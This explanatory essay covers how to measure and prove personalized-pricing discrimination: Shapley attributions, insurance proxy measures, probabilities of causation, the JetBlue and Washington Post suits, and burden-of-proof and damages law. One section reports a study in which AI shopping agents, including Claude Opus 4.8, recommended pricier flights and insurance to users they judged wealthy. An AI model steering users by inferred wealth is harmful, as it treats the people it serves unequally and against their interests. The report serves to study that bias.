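To calculate a Shapley value, an analyst has to decide what price the software would set if it didn't know an input. The two common ways of doing this can produce different values when the inputs are correlated.

Suppose the pharmacy has 1,000 customers, of whom 100 buy sugar-free food, 100 buy diabetic socks and 80 buy both. This time the software charges 36 dollars to anyone who buys the food and 30 dollars to everyone else, and ignores the socks. The average price is 30.60 dollars, so the difference to explain is the 5.40 dollars by which Paul's price exceeds it.

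Under the *marginal* method, the analyst fills in missing inputs with values drawn at random from all customers. If she knows only that Paul buys the socks, she still expects him to pay 30.60 dollars, because she draws his food purchases from everybody. The method therefore attributes all 5.40 dollars to the food and none to the socks.

Under the *conditional* method, she fills in missing inputs from customers who resemble Paul in what she already knows. Of the 100 people who buy the socks, 80 also buy the food, so the average price among them is 30 + 0.8 × 6 = 34.80 dollars. The socks now appear to matter:

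- socks: ½ × (34.80 − 30.60) + ½ × (36 − 36) = 2.10 dollars
- food: ½ × (36 − 30.60) + ½ × (36 − 34.80) = 3.30 dollars.

Both sets of values add up to 5.40 dollars. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a model uses only one of two correlated inputs, and concludes that the conditional method can mislead because it gives credit to the unused input. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) presents the conditional method more favorably, since spreading credit among correlated inputs can reveal hidden relationships. The two methods agree if the inputs are independent.

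The marginal method mixes one customer's inputs with another's, which can create customers who could not exist, such as someone who buys insulin needles every month but has never bought anything else for diabetes. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) warns about such impossible combinations. The software was not trained on customers like that, so its price for one may be meaningless.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither method is best in general. The choice depends on whether the analyst's purpose requires being faithful to the model or to the patterns in the data. That seems right for prices too. If the pharmacy is accused of using sock purchases, the marginal method correctly clears it. But that method can't show whether prices follow diabetes, because the software has no diabetes field and an unused input always gets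 zero credit. With volunteers who disclose whether they have diabetes, an analyst could use the conditional method to give diabetes a share of the credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that crediting unused inputs can help to reveal proxies, as in redlining, where lenders avoided neighbourhoods because of who lived there. It also warns that the analyst then has to model how all the inputs are related, which introduces further errors.

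The choice matters under American credit law, for example. A lender that turns someone down has to give the main reasons, and the official commentary of the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, requires these to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. A lender that relied on the conditional method could list a factor its model never used. This rule would apply to Paul only if he had asked the pharmacy for credit.

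#### Compared with whom?

The seller can also change the answer by choosing a convenient comparison. Under the marginal method, the sugar-free food accounts for 6 dollars of Paul's price compared with Ruth's, 5.40 dollars compared with the average customer's, and only 1.20 dollars compared with the average price paid by people who buy diabetic socks. All three figures are correct, but the last makes the surcharge look small because most people who buy diabetic socks pay it too.

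Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the methods that divide a model's output among its inputs and conclude that all of them depend on choices like these. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that both ranked the inputs identically). They also cite a proof that no method can meet all of a short list of reasonable requirements. An expert for the pharmacy and an expert for Paul could therefore disagree about the most important input even if neither made a mistake. Both should state what they compared his price with and how they filled in missing inputs. If they disagree, it is better to rerun the software with specific purchases changed and see what happens to the price.

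### Putting a dollar figure on a proxy

For claim 4, how much of a price comes from other data revealing a trait, insurance researchers have developed a measure that compares two prices for each customer. The *unaware* price comes from a model trained without the trait, so the other data can stand in for it. The *aware* price comes from a model trained with the trait, which stops the other data from absorbing its effect. That model's prices are then averaged over the trait's possible values in the same way for every customer. The difference between the unaware and aware prices is the proxy effect.

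For a trait that people either have or don't have, it equals

(price if ill − price if healthy) × (chance that a customer with this record is ill − share of all customers who are ill).

In the earlier example, 46% of the customers the software flagged had diabetes, compared with 5% of all customers. If the most profitable price is 36 dollars for someone known to have diabetes and 30 for someone known not to, the proxy effect for a flagged customer is 6 × (0.46 − 0.05) = 2.46 dollars. The effect would be zero if diabetes made no difference to the best price, or if the record gave no information about diabetes.

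Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, applied this measure to about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017. The trait they tested was a low credit score, which is linked to income and race. The proxy effect would give most drivers a discount of at most 23 Canadian dollars. In the worst-affected group, inexperienced drivers without property insurance, the median overcharge was 70 dollars, and claims averaged 540 dollars. The effects averaged zero across all drivers, so an investigator who looked only at the total would have missed them. These figures come from comparing two statistical models of what drivers cost the insurer, so they estimate how much a proxy could cost someone, not what the insurer charged.

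Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, take a similar approach to a price that a company already uses. They measure how far it is from the closest price that doesn't depend on guessing the trait. In one of their examples, a customer's expected cost is 0.5 + X + D, where X is an ordinary rating factor between 0 and 1, and D is 1 for people with the trait and 0 for others. The chance of having the trait equals X. An insurer that doesn't know D would charge 0.5 + 2X, so half of the weight on X comes from the trait. The closest price without the guess is 1 + X. Someone with an X of 0.9 therefore pays 2.30 instead of 1.90, so the guess adds 0.40. They then use Shapley values to work out which inputs are responsible. On real insurance data, they found substantial proxy discrimination against one ethnic group.

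Both methods require knowing which customers have the trait. Insurers often ask about sex but generally don't collect data on ethnicity, according to *New research could deliver fairer insurance deals for customers* from City St George's. For diabetes, an investigator would again need volunteers who disclose their illness.

### From the group to the individual

Even perfect evidence about a group may leave the cause of one person's price uncertain. Suppose the pharmacy is running a test that randomly prices the meter at 30 or 36 dollars, and its software shows the higher price to 20% of customers without a diabetes flag and 35% of those with one. Assume for now that the two groups are otherwise alike. With thousands of customers in each, there is no real doubt that the flag raises prices.

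Now take one flagged customer, Paul, who saw 36 dollars. Out of every 100 flagged customers, 35 see the high price, and about 20 would have seen it without the flag. The flag therefore explains at least 15 of the 35 high prices, and the chance that it explains Paul's is at least

(35 − 20)/35 = 43%.

Statisticians call this chance the *probability of necessity*, the probability that an effect would not have happened without its supposed cause, given that both occurred. Tian and Pearl (2013) prove in *Probabilities of Causation* that the formula gives the lowest possible value of this probability if nothing else links the flag to the price, and the exact value if the flag also never lowers anyone's price.

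The 20% must be the rate for customers without the flag. If it were the rate for all customers, and a tenth of them had the flag, the rate for those without it would be 18.3% and the answer would be 48%.

#### Why 43% is only a minimum

The answer depends on how the software makes its random choices. Suppose it gives each customer a random number between 0 and 1. Here are three programs that all show the high price to 20% of unflagged customers and 35% of flagged ones:

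| How the software decides who sees $36 | Chance that the flag caused a flagged customer's high price |
|---|---|
| Unflagged below 0.20, flagged below 0.35, same number either way | 43% |
| Same cut-offs, but the software draws a new number if the flag changes | 80% |
| Unflagged above 0.80, flagged below 0.35, same number either way | 100% |

Under the first program, the flag never lowers a price, so 43% is exact. Under the second, removing the flag would have given the customer a fresh draw, with an 80% chance of the low price. Under the third, no customer would get the high price both with and without the flag, so the flag raises the price for some people and lowers it for others. Nobody could tell these programs apart by counting prices.

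The log could show whether the flag caused Paul's price. If the pharmacy used the first program and recorded his number as 0.28, he saw 36 dollars because of the flag, since an unflagged customer needed a number below 0.20 to see that price. If his number was 0.12, he would have seen 36 dollars without the flag. The recorded number can replace a 43% chance with a definite answer, which is a good reason to demand the random assignments and the code that used them.

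#### Using what else the pharmacy knows

Without that number, other information about Paul can narrow the range. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) explains that this works with characteristics recorded before the supposed cause took effect. The pharmacy knew where its customers lived before it flagged any of them. Suppose half of the flagged customers and half of the others live in towns, and the rest in villages:

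| | See $36 without the flag | See $36 with the flag | Minimum chance that the flag caused a high price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 10% | 40% | 75% |
| Villages | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| All customers | 20% | 35% | 43% |

Paul lives in a village. The evidence that the pharmacy overcharges flagged customers is as strong as before, but it no longer supports his case. If the flag never lowers a price, the flag did not affect his 36 dollars.

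Flagged customers may also differ from others in ways that affect their prices, for example by living more often in villages. Comparing the two groups' rates then gives the wrong answer, and the investigator needs to know what prices the same customers would have seen without the flag. Suppose that out of 1,000 customers, 35 of the 100 flagged ones and 180 of the others saw the high price of 36 dollars, a total of 215. The pharmacy replays the day with the flag switched off for everyone and reports only the new total, 205. The change doesn't affect the 180 unflagged customers, so 25 flagged customers would still have seen the high price. The flag therefore caused at least 10 of the 35 high prices, or 29%, rather than the 43% that comparing the rates would give.

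Tian and Pearl use the same reasoning in an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, as did 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The trial alone suggests a 12.5% chance that the drug caused a particular death among those given it. But among people who chose for themselves, two of the 1,000 who took the drug died, and 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken it. The 28 deaths among those who avoided it account for all of these, so the drug caused both deaths among those who took it. The numbers are contrived, but the example shows that a trial and ordinary records together can establish the cause of a particular death when neither could alone.

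Some courts have used a simpler rule. In a 2004 case about silicone breast implants, a federal court in California required evidence that implants at least doubled the risk of a disease before accepting that they had caused one woman's illness, according to *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025). Doubling the risk makes the probability of necessity at least 50%. Under that rule, at least 40% of flagged customers would have to see the high price, but only 35% of the pharmacy's did. Because 43% is a minimum for the probability of necessity, missing the threshold doesn't prove that the flag probably made no difference to Paul. Whether 43% is enough depends on the standard of proof.

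All these rates have to come from the same version of the software. If the pharmacy retrained its model in the middle of the month, the monthly average may not describe either version. Tian and Pearl make a related point about using such figures for prediction. We can reasonably assume that a patient's body responds to a drug in much the same way from week to week, but economic conditions change much faster.

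### An experiment with full access

Researchers who build the whole test themselves can control every input and record every step. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, September 2026) did this with AI agents that shop for a user. This is the study in which Claude Opus 4.8 recommended more expensive flights to wealthy people. It doesn't measure price discrimination by sellers, because the agents worked for the buyer and chose from a fixed list of 200 options, each with the same price for every user. But it is a useful test of what happens when someone removes one input from a system that makes guesses about people.

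The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, to cover every combination of five traits: wealth or money trouble, a senior or junior job, a chronic illness or none, a stable or disrupted life, and a rich or poor neighbourhood. The users all made the same requests, and 13 AI models recommended flights, health insurance and graduate programmes to them. For each model, the researchers compared the average price of the options recommended to the 16 wealthy users and the 16 poor ones. Eight models steered wealthy users to more expensive options in every category where the results were reliable.

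They then blocked the agent's access to one trait at a time. These are the gaps in monthly insurance premiums for two of the models:

| Information blocked | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $122 | $284 |
| Finances | −$14 | −$9 |
| Employment | $171 | $317 |
| Health | $126 | $323 |
| Life events | $124 | $287 |
| Neighbourhood | $131 | $317 |

Blocking financial data nearly removed the gap, while blocking employment data raised GPT-5.5's gap by 40%, to $171. The paper's introduction gives this figure, but another passage mistakenly gives $151 for blocking either employment or neighbourhood data. In the detailed results, $151 is Claude Sonnet 5's gap with nothing blocked.

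Blocking financial data would work less well for real people than it did for the 32 users, because real people's jobs and postcodes would still reveal much of their wealth. The 32 users cover every combination of traits, so the wealthy and poor ones had the same mix of jobs, illnesses and neighbourhoods. Once the agent couldn't see their finances, it had no other way to guess their wealth, and the gap was bound to be close to zero.

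The same design helps explain why blocking employment data made the gap larger. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that several kinds of data carry the same information about wealth, so hiding one makes the agent rely more on the others. But half of their wealthy users had junior jobs, which is evidence against wealth. Hiding the job removed that evidence and may have made the agent more confident in its guess. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since the insurance gap grew in ten of the 11 models whose insurance results the researchers considered reliable.

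The agents that had to guess wealth from emails behaved similarly. Claude Opus 4.8's gap for flights was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could read all ten. Giving a system less data about someone can therefore increase the effect of the data that remains.

The researchers also recorded all the data each agent looked up. GPT-5-nano retrieved users' financial details in 87% of trials, but its gap for flights was only $13. Qwen3.5-9B retrieved them in 95% of trials and had a gap of $138. Likewise, a log entry showing that the pharmacy's software read Paul's purchases would not prove that they changed his price. The investigator would still need to change the purchase data and run the software again.

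Half of the invented users had a chronic illness, but the researchers reported only the gaps between wealthy and poor users. Because they balanced the traits, they could regroup the same recommendations by illness and check whether the agents steered ill people to more expensive flights. Insurance results would be harder to interpret, since someone with a chronic illness may have good reason to want a more expensive plan.

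## Proving the case in court

If the facts in Paul's complaint fit an innocent explanation as well as an unlawful one, an American judge will probably dismiss the case before Paul's lawyer sees any of the pharmacy's records. In 2026, customers of an airline and a newspaper tried to avoid dismissal without having seen any internal records.

### The JetBlue and Washington Post lawsuits

On 18 April 2026 a JetBlue passenger trying to get to a funeral complained on X that a fare had risen by $230 in a day. Insurance Journal reports that the airline's account suggested "clearing your cache and cookies or booking with an incognito window". JetBlue later deleted the reply and said it was incorrect. Four days after the exchange, another customer, Andrew Phillips, brought a proposed class action in federal court in Brooklyn.

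Phillips treats the reply as an admission. In his complaint, *Phillips v. JetBlue Airways Corporation* (2026), he alleges that trackers on the airline's website pass customers' data to FullStory, which analyses how visitors use a site, and to PROS, one of the pricing software firms that the FTC studied. Yet he concedes that "surveillance pricing is not illegal in the United States", and sues over the data collection instead. He makes three claims:

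- JetBlue broke the federal wiretap law by letting other companies intercept customers' communications without consent. The law allows damages of $100 a day or $10,000, whichever is greater.
- It deceived customers, in breach of New York law, because its privacy policy didn't mention pricing.
- It broke another New York law by advertising fares that it didn't intend to honour if a customer's data suggested a different price. Here he seeks $500 per violation.

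None of these claims requires Phillips to find a passenger who paid less for the same seat. But the concession may hurt him. The wiretap law generally allows an interception if one party to the communication agrees, and JetBlue was a party to its customers' communications with its website. That exception doesn't apply if the purpose of the interception was to commit a crime or a civil wrong. If setting personalized prices is legal, Phillips has to identify a different wrong, and he points to the disclosure of the data and alleged fraud in the privacy policy. A federal judge in Illinois let a wiretap case continue when the data transfers plausibly broke a Justice Department regulation, according to Law360's *Ad Seller Can't Shake Wiretap Suit Over Temu Data Transfers*. Phillips has no comparable rule about pricing to rely on.

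Phillips also has little evidence that anyone's data changed a fare. He booked a flight from New York to Florida in December 2025 and doesn't allege that its price rose. The website code in his complaint shows JetBlue recording the route, the dates and the type of passenger, all of which an airline needs to quote a fare. The $230 increase happened to someone else, and ordinary dynamic pricing could explain it. The complaint states that Phillips "would not have used a different airline" if he had known about the tracking, though his lawyer presumably meant the opposite.

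JetBlue declined to comment on the lawsuit. It says its fares don't depend on cached data or other personal information, and that all customers have access to the same fares. In a letter published by his office, Democratic Rep. Casar and a senator asked what JetBlue means by "personal". The airline's privacy policy gives examples such as postal and email addresses, so the lawmakers asked whether browsing and shopping habits count too.

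The case could end early if the plaintiff did not pay a higher fare, because federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. JetBlue defeated an earlier wiretap suit over its website on this ground (Kim, 2023, *JetBlue Flies From Wiretap Suit Over Website User Tracking*). In a tracking suit against Crypto.com, a judge found that the data was not sensitive enough for its collection to be an injury (Law360, *Crypto.com Beats Website Users' Tracking Suit, For Now*). A customer who could show that he lost money because of his data would have a much stronger argument for standing.

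A second customer filed a nearly identical suit on 1 May, according to *Surveillance Pricing* (2026), a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker. At the start of July, no judge had ruled on the merits of Phillips's case or certified a class, according to Levine (2026), in *JetBlue Surveillance Pricing Class Action Lawsuit (2026)*.

The case against the Washington Post starts from better evidence. In March 2026 the newspaper's emails to subscribers about their renewal prices included the notice that New York requires for personalized prices. Chelsea Blink, a subscriber in Washington, D.C., filed a proposed class action, *Blink v. WP Company LLC*, in the city's Superior Court on 11 June. She accuses the Post of unfair and deceptive practices under the city's consumer protection law, and of unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep.

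The notice is close to an admission of claim 3 for the prices in those emails. But Blink last renewed in January 2026, two months before they were sent, so she has to show that the Post had already used such an algorithm on her. She paid $42.40 in 2024, $127.20 in 2025 and $148.40 in 2026. An algorithm that had estimated how much she valued the paper could have produced those prices, but so could an introductory offer followed by a general increase.

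Blink dates the practice to at least December 2024, when the Post described its "smart metering" model. That model determines how many free articles visitors can read before they have to pay, which is different from setting a price. The Post hasn't cleared this up. Before the lawsuit, Washingtonian asked the newspaper how its pricing worked, and a spokesperson pointed to a blog post about the metering model (*The Washington Post Is Using Reader Data to Set Subscription Prices*, 2026). Blink also suggests that the algorithm may use race, religion or sex, but nothing in the notice supports that.

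The Post did not immediately respond to Courthouse News' questions about the suit (*Washington Post hit with class action over 'surveillance pricing' scheme*), and there is no known ruling. One possible defence is an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Paul, Weiss used this argument for the car rental firm Avis in another case under the same D.C. law, because Avis's customers had agreed to arbitrate and given up the right to join class actions. Whether it would work against Blink depends on the terms she accepted.

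These cases give sellers a reason to hide personalized pricing. The Post gave its subscribers their best evidence by posting the notice, while a company that denies personalizing prices leaves customers with much less to plead. The law firm Mayer Brown's *New Class Action Targets “Surveillance Pricing”* (2026) advises companies to investigate "under privilege" what their trackers and suppliers do with customers' data, which can keep a lawyer's findings out of a lawsuit. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so Paul's lawyer could still demand the pricing log.

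### Who has to prove what

If Paul gets past this stage with a discrimination claim, the order of proof depends on whether the law requires intent. Suppose he sues in New Jersey, where he can allege disparate impact. Disparate-impact cases usually go in three steps:

1. Paul identifies the pricing rule and shows that it burdens people with diabetes more. In the earlier example of a crude health flag, they saw a price for test strips that was $1.20 higher on average. A gap alone may not be enough. In its 2015 housing case about Texas, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that the defendant's policy caused the gap.
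2. The pharmacy shows that the rule is necessary for a legitimate business purpose.
3. Paul can still win by showing that a less harmful rule would serve that purpose. In the example the flag raised the pharmacy's profit from flagged customers by only about 2%, so a single price for everyone would be a strong candidate.

Plaintiffs have a harder time under laws that require intent, such as Section 1981. An email in which a manager suggests charging diabetics more would prove intent, but few plaintiffs have one. When there is no such evidence, courts often use a method from the employment case *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The plaintiff proves suspicious circumstances, the defendant gives a lawful reason, and the plaintiff tries to show that the reason is false. The defendant only has to state its reason, not prove it, so a pharmacy could easily answer that its software predicted Paul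 would pay 36 dollars. Even if jurors don't believe this, they may still decide that he hasn't proved discrimination. Paul also has to show that the pharmacy chose its prices at least partly because they were harder on ill customers, not just that it knew they were.

EU law puts more of the burden of proof on the seller. Under the directives on race and sex, once a customer proves facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the customer wins unless the seller proves that there was none. These directives don't protect ill shoppers, so Paul would need a national law with a similar rule, such as Belgium's or Britain's.

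In two employment cases, the Court of Justice explained what can shift the burden of proof. In C-109/88 (1989), the Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid everybody in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Employees couldn't tell how the company set them. Among 157 workers, men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The Court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate.

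In C-415/10 (2012), a German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whose listed qualifications matched the job, without interviewing her or giving a reason. The Court held that she had no right to see the file of the person the company hired. But a national court could treat a refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts from which it presumes discrimination, along with her evident qualifications and the lack of an interview.

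### Should an unexplained price count against the seller?

Like Danfoss's pay supplements, an opaque pricing model shows people the result but not the reasons, so they can detect a pattern only by comparing averages. The imagined bookshop's prices were 20% higher on average in streets where most residents were Roma. If a Roma customer could prove that gap across many buyers, a court that followed the Danfoss ruling would make the shop explain it.

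The best argument for making the seller show how it set a price is that only the seller can. It chose the software and could have kept a log. If customers bear the whole burden of proof, a shop that keeps no records is safer than one that keeps good ones. American courts have accepted similar reasoning in wage cases. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the Supreme Court let workers rely on reasonable estimates of their hours when the employer hadn't kept proper records, and left the employer to disprove them. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), it let workers at a pork plant fill a similar gap with average times that an expert had calculated from video recordings.

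Sellers have several replies:

- Danfoss decided what to pay each worker, whereas customers choose what to buy and when. A group that tends to book flights late will pay more on average even if the airline treats everybody identically.
- A shop with thousands of products will have some price gaps between groups by chance, and customers could sue over the largest.
- To disprove discrimination by ethnicity, the shop would need to know its customers' ethnicity, which it usually doesn't and perhaps shouldn't.
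- An explanation could reveal trade secrets.

The last reply is the weakest, since a court can examine the model in private. The first two are good reasons to require more than a difference in average spending. A customer should have to show a gap in the prices offered for the same product at the same time, preferably with a matched test. It then seems fair to make the seller explain the gap. The third reply matters less at that point, because the seller could defend itself with a log showing that the gap had a harmless cause, such as a random price test.

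European lawmakers have done more to ease the burden of proof in cases about wages than in cases about algorithms. EU countries had until June 2026 to adopt a rule that employers who ignore their pay transparency duties must prove they didn't discriminate, even if the worker has no other evidence. A proposed directive on AI liability would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. No court has yet applied the Danfoss ruling to personalized prices.

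Claimants shouldn't expect to win just because the defendant stays silent. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), about a postman whose employer had rejected his job applications, the UK Supreme Court held that the claimant must first prove facts that point to discrimination. The employer hadn't called the managers who rejected him to testify, but the tribunal didn't have to hold that against it.

### Statistics, tests and explanations

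In American federal courts, the judge decides whether jurors may hear an expert. The expert's side must show that her method is probably reliable and that she applied it properly. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges have asked whether others can test the method, how often it errs, whether other experts have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it. A paired test does well on these questions because the pharmacy's expert can repeat it and the significance threshold gives a known rate of false alarms. It does less well if the investigator tried 20 products and reported only the one that showed a price difference, so she should keep a dated copy of her plan.

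If Paul's expert has the old software, rerunning it with different purchases is better still, because both sides can run the same program and should get the same price. Shapley values are easier to challenge because they depend on whom the expert compares Paul with. His lawyer could use them to choose which inputs to change, then show the judge the result of the rerun.

For comparisons between groups, American courts often use a rule of thumb from two Supreme Court cases of 1977, one on jury selection and one on hiring teachers. A difference of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance an unlikely explanation. In the earlier example of 50 customers with diabetes and 50 without who pool their files, suppose that 42 of the 100 are in segment 14. If the segment had nothing to do with diabetes, about 21 of the 42 would be ill, with a standard deviation of

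√(42 × ½ × ½ × 58/99) = 2.5.

If 40 of them are ill, the result is more than seven standard deviations above 21, so chance is no longer a serious explanation. But the calculation doesn't show why the pharmacy created the segment, which a plaintiff has to prove if the law requires intent.

Opponents usually attack a statistical model for the factors it leaves out. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court accepted a study of pay that omitted some factors, because a missing factor normally makes evidence less persuasive rather than inadmissible. But the Court said some studies might be too incomplete to be admitted. The analysis of Chicago's ride fares would be vulnerable to this attack because it compared fares per mile without accounting for trip length.

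#### Who can use a group result

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. In the earlier example of a random price test, the chance that the flag caused Paul's high price was at least 43%. Without other evidence, he could lose. A regulator with the same figures could win, because it only has to prove that the pharmacy used the flag to raise prices, not which customers would have paid less without it.

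The Supreme Court accepted a similar division in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a case about a trucking company that kept Black and Hispanic workers out of its better driving jobs. Once the government had proved that discrimination was the company's regular practice, the company had to show that it had rejected each applicant for a lawful reason. If courts treated prices the same way, the pharmacy would have to produce Paul's random number and show that he would have seen 36 dollars anyway.

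A class action falls between the two. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women employed by Walmart had statistics showing they earned less than men and were promoted less often. The Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million because local managers had made the decisions, so the women had no single company policy to challenge. A pricing algorithm can be the kind of common policy they lacked. But if the flag raised prices only in towns, as in the earlier example, a class that included Paul and the other villagers would contain people the flag never harmed.

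Every member of a class needs a concrete injury to recover damages in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could recover damages for the false label. By the same logic, customers whom a pharmacy flagged as diabetic but never charged more might be unable to recover damages in federal court.

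### How much Paul lost

Suppose Paul wins a case about test strips. The pharmacy charges 20 dollars a box to people who buy sugar-free food and 15 to everybody else. Paul paid 20 and wants five dollars back, but his overcharge depends on what the pharmacy would have charged everyone without personalized pricing. If that price is 17, Paul was overcharged three dollars, and the customers who paid 15 saved two.

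An expert can estimate the 17 from demand. In the earlier example, the strips cost the pharmacy 10 dollars, equal numbers from the two groups bought at 15 dollars, and their elasticities were 2 and 3. At a single price p, the profit from 100 buyers in each group is

(p − 10) × [100 × (15/p)² + 100 × (15/p)³],

which is highest at about $16.80. The answer depends on the mix of customers. If only a tenth of those who buy at 15 dollars also buy sugar-free food, the best single price is about $15.27, and Paul's overcharge rises to $4.73.

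The pharmacy can prove the single price of 17 far more easily than Paul can. It has the sales data, the results of its price tests and perhaps a report in which its own analysts worked out the best single price. Paul's test purchases can reveal the 15 and the 20, but not the 17, which nobody ever saw. He could use the price before personalization began, or the price at a similar shop that doesn't personalize, but both are risky. ZipRecruiter charged $99 before its price experiment, while the best single price in the researchers' model was $327. An employer that paid $400 would have lost $301 by the first measure and $73 by the second. Defendants attack such weaknesses. Law360's *American, JetBlue Oppose Class Cert For Northeast Alliance* reports that, in an antitrust case about their former alliance, the two airlines called the passengers' economic model flawed and argued that nothing showed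 the alliance had raised fares.

Paul can't automatically recover the five dollars. In *J. Truett Payne v. Chrysler* (1981), a car dealer complained that Chrysler's sales incentives made it pay more for cars than its rivals did. The Supreme Court refused to award the price difference automatically and required proof of actual injury. But in *Bigelow v. RKO* (1946), it held that once a plaintiff has shown some loss, a reasonable estimate of the amount is enough if the wrongdoer's own conduct made it uncertain. Paul's lawyer could therefore propose 15 dollars as the benchmark. To argue for 17, the pharmacy would have to show the court how it estimates demand.

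Under a discrimination law, a price of 15 may still be the right benchmark if the court asks what the pharmacy would have charged Paul had it treated him like a customer without diabetes. The Court of Justice has taken this approach to pay, giving workers who suffered discrimination the same terms as the favoured workers until the employer sets up a lawful system.

Under unjust enrichment, Blink's second claim, a court can look at the seller's gain instead. With equal groups of buyers, the pharmacy earns $1,060 from its two prices and about $1,026 from a single price of $16.80, a gain of $34. The 56 customers who paid $20 lost $3.20 each, or $179 in total. The pharmacy gains less than they lost because it charges the other group less and loses some sales at $20. People who didn't buy at that price have no receipt and no overcharge to claim.

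Fixed damages avoid the problem. Blink asks for at least $1,500 per violation, an amount set by the D.C. law, and doesn't need to prove what she would otherwise have paid. Faegre Drinker lists bills with similar provisions, including one in New York with damages of $550 to $5,000 and one in Illinois with $3,000 per violation. If courts counted every sale as a separate violation, damages of $3,000 on a weekly order would total $156,000 in a year, far out of proportion to an overcharge of a few dollars on a box of test strips.

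A court can also order the pharmacy to change its pricing, but deleting the diabetes flag alone would leave the proxies in place. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required the photo app company Everalbum to delete the data and the face recognition models it had built with users' photos. A similar order against the pharmacy would cover segment 14, the models trained on it and any coupons that depend on it. It would also require the pharmacy to keep a log so that someone could check its compliance.
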